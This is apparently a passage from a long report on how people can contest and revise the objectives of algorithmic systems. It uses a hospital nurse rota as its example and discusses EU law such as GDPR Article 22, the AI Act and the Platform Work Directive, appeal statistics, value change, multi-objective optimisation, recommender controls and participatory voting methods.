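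The defender is right that learning should often come first. Nurses who seem to disagree about the value of Sundays may actually disagree about whether a thinly staffed Sunday is dangerous, and evidence could settle that. The defender may also deny that parity exists and say that the undecided nurse doesn't know which option is better for her. That objection would weaken the philosophical argument more than its practical conclusion. Even if one weight were best, the ward would have to choose a rota before anyone knew which, and the nurses who work it would still have a claim to be heard.

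### Profiles written by communities

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes that communities write their own objectives as "value profiles" that software can read. Each user would decide which profiles apply in a given situation. Members who disagree with a profile could "fork" it, which means splitting off and maintaining an altered version. All profiles would have to respect common rules based on human rights, law and widely shared ethical norms.

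A profile might require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. A police force would have to publish its profile, which might weight violent crime at 10 and minor offences at 1. Residents could then dispute the weights before the force bought any software.

The scheme suits a news feed better than a rota. Two people can read different feeds, but 24 nurses have to share one set of night shifts, so forking the profile would not resolve their conflict. Mayer acknowledges that communities could become isolated camps, that large groups could dominate small ones, and that managing several profiles could overwhelm users. The proposal is a design for future research, and its effects on real communities are unknown.

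### What European law provides

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exemptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

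Hirsbrunner and Kleemann describe two distinctions, drawn by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, that help in judging such rights. The first is whether the law sets deadlines and procedures for contesting a decision or simply declares the right and leaves others to fill in the details. Article 22 mostly does the latter. The second is whether the law also gives grounds on which a challenge can succeed. A nurse who has only a right to object must persuade her manager that a rota is unfair. If she also has a right to eleven hours' rest, she only has to show that she got less.

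The word "solely" excludes many cases. If the ward manager genuinely reviews each rota and can change it, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion by holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated suspensions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two legal bases for the fine, Article 22 and the duty to inform people how their data is used. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's system could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Uber has appealed, as Rijo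 (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which shows that a small group can prompt action on a practice that affects many more people. It also took a long time, since the authority was judging conduct from 2018 to 2022. The authority objected to the lack of warning and human review. Uber could provide both and still set the minimum rating itself.

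Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 itself gives no right to have the decision changed. The ward's program may fall outside Article 86, because the Act's high-risk list covers software that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and a rota built from requests may use neither.

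Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to use the article should check whether later amendments affect the system in question.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps, a group that would include agency nurses but not Ana. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) adds that only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing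 their systems, and give workers a private channel to communicate and organise.

| Right | One decision | The rule | The objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if solely automated and significant | Only indirectly, through regulators and courts | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation only | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive, individual rights | Yes | Information, but no direct challenge | No |
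| Platform Work Directive, consultation | No | Yes, before a change | Possibly, if the change involves it |

Consultation comes closest to letting participants contest the objective, but it doesn't give them a veto. It also depends on the platform planning a change, so representatives may have no occasion to challenge an objective that the platform intends to keep.

Courts can sometimes reject a rule under other laws. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 case in Bologna about the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The court found this unlawful. The ruling addressed how the system treated every rider, which an individual appeal for a better shift would not have done.

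Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law by the start of the month. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

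The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and their new rights to contest decisions are not yet fully in effect in most member states.

### Whether people appeal, and whether it helps

Appeals can correct many mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures rely on workers' own accounts and do not show how many appealed. Being cleared would not necessarily replace the income they lost while deactivated.

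American health insurance has better figures on how often people appeal. In 2023, insurers running Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older Americans, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. The health research organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed against fewer than 12% of the refusals. Insurers wholly or partly reversed their decision in about 82% of those appeals.

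These decisions involve staff as well as software, so they are evidence about appeals in general. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so we can't infer that 82% of all refusals were mistaken. But if even a quarter of the refusals that nobody appealed would have been reversed, about 700,000 requests failed for lack of an appeal. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system treats people well.

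Experiments have produced mixed results on whether letting people contest a decision makes the process seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a hypothetical loan decision. Participants thought the process was fairer when they could contest the result, but human oversight made no detectable difference. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several forms of appeal against decisions to remove social media content or users. None made the process seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal.

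The settings may explain the difference. People imagining a loan could assume the bank would take their objection seriously, while people dealing with Facebook already had an opinion about the company. Neither result shows whether an appeal leads to better decisions. Perceived fairness is a poor measure of contestability, because an organisation could raise it with a polite appeals process that changes nothing.

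In the Facebook experiment, people had a form for appealing a decision against them. Some also used it to challenge the rule behind the decision, the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer with authority over only the decision would have had to ignore these broader objections.

### Objections to relying on challenges

A right to object helps people who have the time, knowledge and confidence to use it. A nurse with two jobs may not have a free evening to prepare a case, and an agency nurse may fear losing future shifts if she complains. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. People under that pressure are unlikely to challenge the ratings.

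Hirsbrunner and Kleemann think the operator should have to show that a decision was fair, instead of the person having to show that it was not. Unions and other representatives can bring cases for people who are afraid to do so themselves, and one successful challenge to a rule can help everyone the rule covers.

Organisations can also set up channels purely for show. A hospital might invite comments on the rota every spring and never act on them. This would be harder to hide if the hospital had to answer each challenge with reasons and publish how many challenges had changed a decision, how many a rule and how many the objective. If none changed the objective for several years, that would not prove bad faith, because the nurses might be content with its weights, but they could use the figures to ask why.

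Others worry that people will complain strategically. If the manager moves a night shift whenever someone appeals, every nurse has reason to appeal, and the nights will go to those least willing to do so. Requiring evidence would help, but it would also add to the burden on people with genuine problems. It may work better to treat repeated appeals on the same subject as a challenge to the rule and put them to the whole ward. A nurse who argues for a new rule on night shifts has to live under it too, so she has less to gain from exaggerating. Her motives may still be selfish, but her colleagues can judge the proposal on its merits.

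The last difficulty is computing time. To judge a challenge to an objective, people need to know what the system would have done with a different one, which means running it again. An optimiser can do one run quickly. The Suita program solved eight months of rosters in about three minutes. But testing every combination of three possible values for each of its thirteen weights would take about 1.6 million runs, or nearly nine years if they were done one after another.

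A nurse who thinks 0.8 is too high can ask for one run at 0.7 instead of all of those runs, and the ward can compare the two rotas the same afternoon if the hospital has kept the data and the version of the program it used. Testing a different objective is much more expensive when the objective is built in by training, as in a language model, because the system may have to be trained again. Even a quick rerun shows only how the program would have treated the requests that nurses actually made. They might have made different requests under different weights, and the ward can find that out only by trying those weights for a while.

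## Objectives that can be revised after a system is in use

Suppose the nurses try a coverage weight of 0.7 for three months and prefer it to 0.8. The hospital needs a way to adopt the new weight, and to revise the formula again if the nurses' views change. *Design for value change* (van de Poel, 2018) observed that researchers working on building values into technology had paid little attention to how values change while people are using it.

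### Five kinds of value change

*Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) describes five kinds of change. The last column applies them to the ward.

| Kind of change | Example | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value for energy technology | Staff come to value being unreachable when off duty |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Noise complaints made health relevant to wind turbines | Nurses find that the shift pattern ruins their sleep |
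| Priorities change | Car designers gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians | Staff want rest to count for more against coverage |
| The meaning of a value changes | Privacy came to mean control of data more than a room of one's own | A fair share of nights stops meaning an equal share |
| The requirements change | The EU banned battery cages for hens | A new rule lengthens the minimum rest between shifts |

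Changing the weights directly addresses only a change in priorities. Someone still has to add a measure of sleep to the formula if sleep becomes a concern, or rewrite the calculation if people's understanding of fairness changes. A hospital that lets nurses adjust the 0.8 weight makes one kind of revision easy, but the other four remain as hard as before.

*Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age* (Fischer, 2026) describes a fatal case in which designers overlooked a concern. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required strong cockpit doors that only people inside could unlock. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The designers had aimed to keep intruders away from the controls, so adjusting the strength of the door would not have helped. Regulators instead required a second person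 in the cockpit whenever one pilot left.

Designers can use small trials to discover some of the concerns they missed. People near someone wearing Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, felt that it invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording. Van Der Weij and colleagues therefore recommend experimenting before a large launch and monitoring the system afterward.

They also recommend three design strategies. An adaptable design lets people change the system itself, as when users alter an app's settings. Flexibility in use lets people use the same system in different ways, as when nurses swap shifts under an unchanged rota. Value robustness means that a design stays good enough under several weightings of values.

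These strategies are mainly for changes that come from outside the system. If Ben has come to expect less because of the rota, adapting it to his reduced wishes would make things worse.

### A rota for more than one set of values

Suppose rota A scores 10 for coverage and 3 for rest, and rota B scores 7 for both. The weights on coverage and rest add up to 1.

| Weight on coverage | Rota A | Rota B |
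|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Average | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Rota A scores 1.6 points higher than rota B under today's weights, but B is better on average. If rest becomes more important, the ward won't regret having chosen B.

The result depends on which future weights the designer includes. With weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, A would average 7.9 and score clearly higher. A manager who wanted A could get it by treating large changes in values as unrealistic, so the nurses should have a say in which future weights to include.

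Van Der Weij and colleagues use both "good enough under every weighting" and "best on average", but these are different standards. If A's rest score rose to 4.5, its average would be 7.25, slightly above B's. But A would still score only 5.6 at a coverage weight of 0.2. A ward that set a minimum of 6 under every weighting would reject A and keep B.

Robustness is most useful when a decision is expensive to reverse, such as the design of a building or a ten-year contract. It offers little protection against a value that nobody has thought of, because a robust option might do just as badly as a less robust one on something that the scores don't measure.

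### Weights, menus and uncertainty

An ordinary optimiser combines coverage and rest into one total before it searches for a rota. A multi-objective optimiser keeps the scores separate, so it can find good rotas for many different weights in advance. Here A is the better rota if the weight on coverage is above 4/7 (about 0.57), and B is better below that. The hospital could store both rotas and switch between them when the weights change. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) points to similar work in reinforcement learning, where researchers have built agents that follow several moral values at once.

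The hospital could instead show people the rotas and let them choose without setting any weights. The usual display, called the Pareto front, contains every rota that can't be improved on one score without getting worse on another.

Suppose rota C scores 8.5 for coverage and 4.5 for rest. Whatever the weights, A or B has a higher total than C. But if the ward wants at least 8 for coverage and 4 for rest, only C qualifies. A display would show C, but a slider that changed the weights would never select it.

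People can choose only from the options a system shows them. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, warn that a system which picks those options can leave people with only the appearance of control. If a program calculated a thousand rotas for nurses and showed them five, the nurses would need to know how it chose those five.

Another approach, associated with Stuart Russell, is the uncertain optimiser. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a model of it that is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The machine assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's actions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding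 the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment should mean an ongoing process between people and machines, which is broader than matching one objective function to another.

A system that is uncertain about what people want may still adapt slowly when their preferences change. Suppose a scheduler has years of records of Ana, a nurse, choosing night shifts, and gives a 99.9% probability that she prefers them. It assumes that each month a nurse who prefers nights has a 10% chance of asking for days, and a nurse who prefers days has an 80% chance. Each request for days therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers days by eight. The odds start at 1 to 999, so Ana has to ask four months in a row before the scheduler puts the probability that she prefers days above 50%.

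The delay occurs because the simplest version of the model assumes that preferences never change, so it treats a real change as a slip. The more evidence the scheduler has of Ana's earlier preference, the longer it takes to detect the change. If it allowed a 2% chance each month that her preference had changed, it could never start a month more than 98% sure of her current preference, and two requests in successive months would be enough to detect the change.

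| Approach | What can change later | Who can change it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set later | How much each aim counts | Whoever controls the setting | The list of aims and how the program measures them |
| Displayed trade-offs | Which rota the ward uses | Whoever chooses from the display | The aims, and how the program decides what to show |
| Uncertain objective | The system's estimate of what people want | Participants, but only through their behaviour | The preferences it considers possible, how it interprets behaviour, and whose behaviour counts |

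The uncertain system needs the least effort from the nurses but is the hardest for them to challenge. A nurse can point to a weight of 0.8 and propose another number, which is harder to do with a probability that a program has inferred from years of requests. For a shared rota, the cruder method of using explicit weights may therefore be better.

Some parts of an objective should probably stay fixed. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme for systems in which law and safety rules set fixed limits and people negotiate the remaining choices while the system runs. For example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey airspace rules, but how much it may disturb wildlife can change with the season. Designers specify how the system will collect preferences and detect conflicts, but not the preferences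 themselves. The paper notes that existing methods of automated negotiation deal mainly with prices and resources, which are easier to compare than ethical preferences.

All of this assumes that someone on site can change the objective. Fischer points out that communities can't modify the centrally trained language models they increasingly depend on. A hospital that builds a scheduling assistant on such a model can change the assistant's instructions and the documents it consults, but the company that trained the model controls the rest. Fischer would require these companies to accept community oversight, though he expects central control to persist because of cost, technical complexity and safety.

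### Specifying only what is essential

Designers can also avoid locking in the wrong objective by specifying less. In 1976 the social scientist Albert Cherns published a set of principles for socio-technical design, including "minimal critical specification". *Socio-technical Design* states this principle as "No more should be specified than is absolutely essential", though the essentials must be specified.

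STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* emphasises one reason for this principle, which is to keep options open for people who will do the job in future. To do that, a designer would leave open parts of the objective as well as the method. The ward might specify safe staffing and minimum rest, and let each year's staff decide whether spreading weekends evenly matters. People often interpret the principle more narrowly, as advice to give a group clear objectives and let it decide how to achieve them. Under that interpretation, nurses could choose how to reach a high score but could not question the score.

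Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, applies the older principles to AI. He recommends setting few strict rules, so that teams can decide when to use an AI system and whether to accept its output. He also prefers temporary, easily reversed interventions over stopping a whole system, which can be dangerous if some people don't know it has stopped. On the ward, a manager could write the Christmas rota by hand and leave the program running for January.

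*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a "minimum sufficient specification" for AI agents that write software. The idea is that more detailed instructions prevent misunderstandings and rework up to a point, beyond which the extra detail takes more effort than it saves. A task needs more detail if it is ambiguous, has a large impact, or is hard to undo or check. The AI may draft the specification and ask questions about it, but an authorised person has to commit to what it means. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

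Cherns's principle was meant to leave room for workers, while the newer proposal concerns the cost of writing and correcting software. This difference matters because an AI system can fill a gap in its instructions before any worker notices it. If the ward's specification doesn't mention weekends, nurses drawing up their own rota will discuss them, but a program will assign them without discussion. A short specification therefore protects participants only if it also states which decisions are theirs to make.

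### What people do with controls on their feeds

Most of the evidence on adjustable objectives comes from social media and other recommender systems, where one person can change their feed without changing anyone else's. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes several recent controls. Threads has tested letting people ask in plain language for more or less of a topic, TikTok offers topic sliders, and Bluesky lets people choose among feeds built by independent developers.

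Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, report a study of 102 Americans, whom they recruited in late 2021. Everyone could vote articles up or down. Half could also see what the system had inferred about their politics and interests, and change it with sliders. The system ranked articles by

score = λ × predicted liking + (1 − λ) × (topic match + political match) / 2.

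The sliders affected the two matches. The researchers set λ, which determined how much the sliders mattered.

People who started with extreme articles were more likely to move towards moderate ones if they had the sliders. But among people who started with less extreme articles, those with sliders were somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes. The political diversity of the recommendations fell in both groups. These results are fairly encouraging if the sliders were meant to give people what they wanted, but the sliders didn't work if they were meant to broaden people's reading. No control that follows users' wishes can guarantee broader reading.

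Controls in ordinary language seem easy to use. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), people rated their satisfaction at 5.7 on average when they could describe the films they wanted, and 4.9 when they had only filters. They reported no significant increase in effort. In a study with ten participants, *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) compared three sets of controls for building a Bluesky feed. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work. It mattered more whether people could check that a change had worked and fix it if it hadn't.

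A 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, which Tech and Social Cohesion cites, describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who kept seeing distressing medical content despite asking more than 100 times to see less of it.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) includes a stricter test of whether a control has a noticeable effect. In an experiment with 250 people, participants used sliders to rate how much various values mattered to them, and a program re-ranked their X feeds accordingly. They then saw the new feed beside X's own ranking, in random order and without labels, and earned a bonus if they identified theirs correctly in all four trials. A hospital could test its own weights similarly. If nurses can't tell a rota made with a weight of 0.8 from one made with 0.7, a right to vote on that weight is of little use to them.

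People may also lose interest in using controls. In the doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) analysed how 33 people used an experimental video platform over ten rounds of ten videos each. In a survey, 27 of them said they were willing to use its controls. Actual use was high at first and then declined slightly. Prompts raised it in the two rounds in which they appeared, but it then fell back. Nearly all the participants were in their twenties, and the study was too short to show how often people would adjust a feed they had used for years.

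Field trials on Bluesky are more realistic but involve unusually interested users. In *Bonsai* (2025), 15 people built feeds and used them for a median of 11 days, and five had already used other custom feeds. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a researcher-run feed of academic papers that has attracted sustained use. The paper notes that Bluesky users may be more willing than others to adopt such controls because they are already used to choosing an algorithm.

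### A legal right to a feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use a profile of the user. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that this requirement also covers recommended advertisements. Users can therefore reject one kind of objective, but the platform still designs the alternative.

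A Dutch case shows how much depends on the interface. The campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the unprofiled feed hard to find and switched people back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved between sections. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember each user's choice and make the unprofiled feed easy to reach. The court found that making people choose again and again "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy" (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

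Meta changed the design for most Dutch users in January 2026, though about 4% didn't get it until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order that month and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The problem extends beyond Meta's apps. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found limited access to unprofiled feeds on TikTok and Snapchat as well as Facebook. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained about YouTube and argued that users shouldn't have to search through many settings. Official audits may miss such defects. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that audits of these controls overlook how people experience them, and that the audit reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical.

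The number of people who would use an easy, lasting option is still uncertain. In *Contesting personalized recommender systems*, a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations. Actual use could be much lower, since the survey measured intentions. According to KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional feature reminding them to take a break. TikTok at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. A company that sets such a limit is still judging the control by the old objective of keeping people on the app.

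In August 2025 the European Commission advertised for outside experts to study, among other things, how often people switch to an unprofiled feed. The Dutch order offers a good opportunity to study how design affects that choice. If far more people keep the unprofiled feed in the Netherlands than in similar countries with the old design, that design is partly responsible for low use elsewhere. Opting out still might not undo a feed's influence, since people on X kept following accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

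### Who may revise a shared objective

Nurses can't each choose their own staffing formula, because they share night shifts. Tzeng and Dignum stress that combining people's values is a question of social choice, which optimisation can't settle.

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, is one of the best-known attempts to let participants set a shared objective. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food to organisations that need it. A small group of donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program used each participant's answers to build a model of that person's priorities, and participants could also write their own scoring rules.

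Each model then voted on every donation by ranking the possible recipients and giving them points according to rank. The recipients with the most points went to the top of a list for the charity's staff. Participants felt that their models represented them and thought the process was fairer. The algorithm also distributed donations more equitably. Unlike the players in Democratic AI, who voted between finished rules, these participants helped decide what the rule should take into account.

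Later exercises have involved more people but given each less to do. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers, compared their judgments with its published rules, and changed some rules where the two differed.

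Both consultations were serious, but the companies designed them and decided what to do with the results. Participants had no right to reopen the question a year later, so the companies kept the power to revise the objective.

Large exercises also need a way to protect minorities. The 2023 project favoured statements that had support in each of the main opinion groups. One way to measure this is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 18 of the ward's 24 nurses have no young children and six do, and the nurses vote on two proposals separately:

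| Proposal | No young children | Young children | Total votes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works equal nights | 16 of 18 | 1 of 6 | 17 | 0.15 |
| Parents of babies work half as many | 11 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 16 | 0.51 |

The equal-nights proposal wins by one vote, but the product strongly favours the other proposal. But the method protects only the groups it identifies. If Ana were the only parent of a baby, her objection would be lost in a larger group. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right size of group is difficult, because any group can be divided further. They also criticise methods that add up responses without considering who has power over whom.

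Requiring agreement across groups can also leave out what a minority most needs. The 2023 exercise didn't adopt a proposal that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, because the opinion groups disagreed about it. The requirement protects people from new rules they reject, but it doesn't help them change a situation that already harms them.

People who join after a vote have no say in it. If a fifth of the nurses leave each year, only about a third of those who voted on a formula will still be there after five years. WeBuildAI's method could make this worse, because a model of a person's preferences can still be used to cast her vote after she has changed her mind or left. The hospital could delete each model after a year unless the person it represents renews it, and hold a new vote whenever a third of the staff has changed.

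### Objections to easy revision

Frequent revision can make life unpredictable for staff. At a coverage weight of 0.58, rota A scores 7.06 and rota B scores 7, but at 0.56, A scores only 6.92 and B still scores 7. A tiny change in the weight could switch the rota and force staff to rearrange their childcare. The ward could give three months' notice of any change, or keep the present rota unless a new one scores clearly higher.

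Revising objectives quickly also risks treating a temporary compromise as a change of values. Tzeng and Dignum note that people often compromise for a while and later return to what they care about. Nurses who accept extra nights during a flu outbreak may still value rest as much as before, but a system that learned from those months could keep assigning the extra nights after the outbreak ends.

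Another objection is that a few people may capture the process. Suppose five nurses set the weight on coverage by averaging their answers, which are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.68. The nurse who answered 0.9 could raise it to 0.70 by answering 1.0, so she has a reason to exaggerate. If the ward used the middle answer instead, the result would be 0.6 whether she said 0.9 or 1.0. As long as each nurse prefers results closer to her own ideal, nobody would gain by misreporting that ideal.

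Using the middle answer removes one form of manipulation, but it ignores how much the result matters to each person. It also doesn't change who turns up, who writes the question or who decides what goes on the list. Fischer asks whether the people most harmed by a badly framed system are also the least able to help reframe it. An agency nurse who works on the ward twice a month probably won't attend a meeting about weights, even though the formula determines whether she gets work there. Paying people for the time they spend taking part and giving agency staff a representative would help more than a cleverer voting rule.

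The system may also have shaped the opinions that people use to revise it, so retraining may not undo reward lock-in, and a vote may not either. If nurses have never had a free Sunday, they may vote to give Sundays a low weight. When a designer changes one part of a system that learns from behaviour, other parts may change too. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a small change to the ranking led the recommender itself to adapt.

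The ward could reduce this problem by trying each of two formulas for three months before voting. A platform could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an earlier version and publish the comparison, as a model law from the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes. Both methods give people experience of an alternative, though neither shows what they would have wanted without any system.

Most people may never revise an objective, even when they can. Fischer notes that someone who accepts a default may be sensibly saving their attention for other things. For most participants, then, the default is the objective, and a designer can't excuse a bad one by pointing to a settings page. On a ward, a few active participants can still make revision worthwhile, because a change to the shared formula reaches everyone. Low use is a more serious weakness in a personal feed, where a change helps only one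 person.

### Review dates, records and supermajorities

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review date: the formula continues unless people change it | Neglect, and objections that nobody has felt able to raise | The review can become a formality |
| Expiry date: the formula ends unless people renew it | Inertia, and formulas that outlast their supporters | The ward needs a fallback, which will favour someone |
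| Public record of every change | Quiet changes by one person | It reveals a change but doesn't prevent it |
| Supermajority | Sudden changes, and narrow majorities that override others | It protects whatever is already in place |
| Trial period with automatic return | Untested changes, and opinions formed under only one system | A short trial can miss slow effects |

Review dates take the least effort of these and deal best with Ana's problem, because they prompt the hospital to reconsider the formula even if nobody complains. They are weaker if the manager who likes the formula also runs the review. An expiry date requires those who want to keep the formula to make the case for it, but a ward can't go without a rota, so it needs a fallback. If the fallback is last year's formula, its supporters can keep it by refusing to agree to anything. Equal weights would suit nurses who care about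 rest more than a manager who cares about coverage, even though they might look neutral.

A record of changes would have exposed the director who, before an inspection, halved the weight on nurses' preferences. It should include who made each change, why, and the rota the old formula would have produced. Herrmann and colleagues want designers to be able to trace each value through design decisions to its results. That tracing would let nurses see whether a new weight had done what its supporters promised.

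Supermajority rules need the most care. When the ward voted 17 to seven for equal nights, a two-thirds rule, which requires 16 votes, wouldn't have protected Ana. A three-quarters rule, which requires 18, would have, but it would also let seven nurses keep a formula that 17 wanted to replace. A high threshold suits a basic protection, such as minimum rest, better than it suits the formula's weights. People like Ana, whom the existing rules don't yet protect, still need another route. The hospital could let any nurse ask an independent reviewer for an exemption without first having to win 18 votes.

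How often to hold a review depends on how quickly people's circumstances change and how much they have built around the current rules. Herrmann and colleagues favour a cycle in which people adapt a system as they use it and periodically restructure it to incorporate what they have learned. On the ward, nurses could swap shifts freely during the year, and the annual review could look at which swaps they kept making. If parents regularly traded the same early shifts, the ward could write that pattern into the formula so that parents would not have to find a willing colleague every month.
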